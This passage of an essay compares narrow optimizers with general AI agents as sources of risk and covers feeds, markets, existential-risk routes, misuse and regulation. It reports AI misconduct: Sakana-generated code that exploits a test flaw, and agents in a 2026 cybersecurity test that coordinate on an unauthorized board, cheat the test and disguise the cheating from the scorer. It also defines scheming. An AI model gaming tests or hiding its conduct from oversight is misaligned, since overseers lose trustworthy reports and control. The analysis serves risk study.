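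Switching a system off can also do harm if others depend on it, as when trading systems paused automatically in 2010 and left some shares with almost no buyers. Before installing a kill switch, a firm or regulator needs to know how using it would affect others.

### Feeds without profiling

The European Union requires large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. This leaves the ranker running but lets people avoid it. They can do so without proving that the ranker harmed them, and regulators don't have to decide what a good feed would contain.

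Offering a chronological feed may not do much for people who have already used a ranked one, since they may keep following accounts the algorithm suggested. New users might benefit more, but they have to know about the option and choose it. Platforms have a reason to make choosing it difficult, since chronological feeds get less engagement. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one.

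The law also doesn't require the alternative to be chronological. A platform can offer a list of the most popular posts in a country, which needs no profile of the user. Such a feed can't target one person's weaknesses, but it still selects for engagement, so the posts that anger the most people may come first.

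## Which threat models change

Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic harm, and say that accidents make all three worse. For systems that can't plan, some of these threats disappear and accidents matter much more.

### Scheming and deception

*Scheming* means that an AI system behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue other goals later. To do this, the system needs information about its overseers and what they would do if they discovered those goals. A narrow optimizer lacks this information, so it can't scheme.

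Behavior that looks like scheming can still evolve, as it did in Ofria's programs that stopped copying themselves during tests. But this behavior works only against tests like the ones that selected it. Unlike a schemer, which might recognize an unfamiliar test, an evolved program can evade one only by luck. A new kind of test therefore provides good evidence about a narrow optimizer the first time it is used, but worse evidence once a company starts keeping whichever versions pass.

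A system's owners may also use it to deceive. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. The people behind the software knew about regulators, although the software itself had no information about them.

### Accidents among connected systems

Accidents can happen without a hostile system, and connected narrow optimizers have already caused several. The International Monetary Fund expects more. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, notes that herding is not new but warns that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional funds, which makes price swings larger if many of their models react alike. He thinks future flash crashes may come less from coding errors, like Knight Capital's, and more from many AI systems reacting to the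 same information at once.

This is a forecast, and Adrian considers AI's effects on markets largely positive in normal conditions. He also warns that regulation could add to the problem if supervisors favor a few approved AI providers, because firms would then depend on the same ones and might fail together.

The warning applies to language models as well as narrow optimizers. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) argues from fund simulations that the type of algorithm is itself a source of instability, since Q-learners and language models failed in different ways. A regulator who asks firms only whether they use AI would miss this difference.

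### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the *decisive* route, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse.

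The second definition does not require a system to understand what it is doing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many systems and not attributable to any single one.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake media, mass surveillance, unemployment and unstable automated markets have left society fragile. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets collapse, and riots and wars follow. Narrow optimizers could make the markets unstable, but most of the story depends on AI assistants, capable agents and people who misuse them.

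She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is an awkward example, because it disrupted the whole world without causing an unrecoverable collapse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like hers contain only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people would notice the damage, organize and resist. In a simple model, the outcome depends on how much damage people repair. Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage a year, and society collapses if the total reaches 60. If people repair a fifth of the total each year, damage levels off at 25, where repairs match new damage, and society never collapses. If they repair only a twentieth, damage heads toward 100, and society collapses in year 18.

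Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but argues that the capacity for repair shrinks as damage builds up. Neither paper measures that capacity. Narrow optimizers probably reduce it in one way, because some of their damage is hard to see. For years, nobody corrected the health care algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs, because it appeared to be working.

### Processes that no single agent drives

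Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that continue regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for governments to follow. They supply people with cheap goods for a while, but eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The ending is the same because competition keeps rewarding faster production. He concludes that fixing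 or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

This kind of competition resembles a selection process, because it keeps the companies that produce the most and has no model of the results. But the companies' software is very capable, and critics of the post argued that if each company's AI really served its shareholders, it would warn them that they were about to run out of air. The disaster therefore seems to require ordinary misalignment. Critch replied that boards would tell their automated executives to stop checking in, because checking in slows a company down, and that every board would wish the others would stop too.

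The objection is a good one against his story but weaker against narrow optimizers. An automated executive could explain the danger and negotiate with its rivals, but a pricing table can't, so any warning has to come from people, who may not be watching.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any AI system seeking power. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, companies would no longer need workers, and governments that taxed AI profits would have less reason to represent citizens. People might try to use political power to protect their economic position, but companies could use their growing wealth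 to influence politics.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own the machines and receive the income. Many people might lose influence, but it is hard to see why the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would lose theirs if their AI told them the truth. So the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. The author guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. Much depends on what "solved" means, since an AI that does what its developer wants could still serve everyone else badly.

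Narrow optimizers add little to the threat of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues mention that software already makes some choices about trading, logistics and product recommendations. But they contrast AI that could replace people at almost any mental task with earlier machines, which automated specific tasks and left people to move into other work. Narrow optimizers resemble the earlier machines because they also automate specific tasks.

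### Misuse

A narrow optimizer can't refuse a harmful objective, because it has no information about what its results are for. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes how Fabio Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a drug-design program that normally rewarded useful biological effects and penalized predicted toxicity. For a conference on chemical and biological security, they reversed the penalty so that the program favored toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic.

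Nobody made or tested the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, not that the molecules are toxic. The highest predictions are especially doubtful because the toxicity score is a proxy, and a search for extreme scores tends to find the proxy's mistakes. Someone who wanted to cause harm would still have to make a substance and use it, and the experiment did not address either problem.

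A search can find some known dangerous molecules even if it wasn't designed to look for those particular ones. A language model can learn to refuse a request for such molecules, but a search program needs outside controls. Ekins recommends limiting access, keeping a person involved and training scientists to recognize possible misuse.

### Systems that combine both kinds

Language models now direct evolutionary searches. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote code for graphics chips and an evolutionary process kept the fastest versions. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users found that one program with a claimed 150-fold speedup was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that some of the code had exploited a flaw in the tests and avoided the check for correct results.

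A language model makes this kind of search much faster by skipping options that are unlikely to work. In the earlier example of a ten-step disaster with 100 options at each step, a blind search that gets a reward every five steps may need 2 × 10¹⁰ tries. If a language model narrows each step to five plausible options, including the right one, the search needs at most 2 × 5⁵ = 6,250 tries. One of the best reasons not to fear blind search is that it is slow, and that reason is much weaker for these hybrids.

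General systems can also write narrow ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, combines language models with evolutionary search. It produced a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers, which Google says recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The rule runs without access to the knowledge of the model that wrote it, much as the 2010 selling program ran without its programmers' knowledge of markets. An agent could write trading or ranking rules in the same way. If many firms used the same agent, their rules might share its blind spots.

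The agent could instead stay involved, watching the results and adjusting the rule. The combined system would then have a general world model and might notice an accident early. It could also plan to exploit people, which the rule alone could not. The threat therefore depends on whether the agent is still active while the rule runs, and on what the agent is trying to achieve.

Feeds are harder to classify. The ranker on X uses the same kind of neural network as xAI's Grok language model, but it learns from records of engagement, so the design alone doesn't give it general knowledge. Google researchers described a YouTube recommender in 2025 that starts from a trained language model and then learns from what people watch. This recommender may retain a lot of information about people. If its only objective is the next click, training does little to reward using that information to plan, but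 longer-term objectives would make concerns about manipulation and deception relevant again.

### What the law covers

Some AI laws identify dangerous systems by how much computing their training used. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The Q-learning sellers took about 850,000 periods to settle. At a generous 100 operations per update, each program used about 10⁸ operations, 10¹⁷ times less than the EU threshold. Any threshold low enough to include these programs would also include most other software.

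The thresholds are meant for general models, so this is a gap only if no other rule applies. The AI Act also regulates systems by use. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the safe operation of power supplies, and sets requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A small model can therefore face strict rules, but only if its use is on the list:

| System | EU AI Act | Other EU law |
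|---|---|---|
| Fixed selling rule | Probably not an "AI system" | Rules on algorithmic trading |
| Q-learning price setter | Usually not high-risk | Competition law, if firms coordinate |
| Video ranker | Usually not high-risk | Digital Services Act |
| Credit-scoring model | High-risk | Data protection and consumer credit law |

The first row follows from the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and is not meant to cover rules written only by people. The 2010 selling program would probably not be covered. An identical rule might be covered if a language model had written it, but the Act is unclear on this. Trading law fits this case better because it requires safeguards such as kill switches whether or not a program counts as AI.

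Rules that depend on communication or intent have a different gap, because these systems may cause harm without either. US antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and separate Q-learners can keep prices high without one. A California law that took effect in 2026 restricts pricing software that competitors share, which could help in cases like RealPage but not when each firm's own program learns to collude. US law defines spoofing partly by the intent to cancel an order, but a learning program might place and cancel orders only because that pattern has been profitable. EU rules on market manipulation depend mainly on whether orders give misleading signals, so they could cover this case more easily.

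Regulators could also judge pricing programs by their behavior. An audit could force one program to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. But matching a competitor's price cut is normal competition, and a careless rule would discourage it. A brief price war followed by a return to high prices is more suspicious. Testing for this pattern would require access to both firms' programs, or good simulations of them.

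Kasirzadeh suggests centralized control for decisive risks and, for accumulative risks, separate monitoring bodies that share data. The second approach suits narrow optimizers, since a financial regulator is more likely than an agency that looks for very large models to recognize a bad selling rule.

### Why general agents still come first

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a strong argument against making narrow optimizers the main concern. OpenAI agents carried it out during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes findings by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk. About 1,200 supposedly separate agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, agents developed a general way to cheat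 on the test. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate to the automatic scorer.

The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so this was partly a familiar proxy failure. But a narrow optimizer could hardly have carried out the same attack. The agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and acted on beliefs, some of them wrong, about what the scorer would detect. Few of those steps would have earned a reward by themselves, so blind search would have had almost nothing to guide it.

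General agents are improving quickly, while a Q-learning table becomes more dangerous mainly when people give it control over more systems. AI developers therefore have good reason to focus most of their safety work on general agents. Regulators of markets and online platforms have less reason to do so, because many of the programs they oversee can do serious damage but can't scheme.
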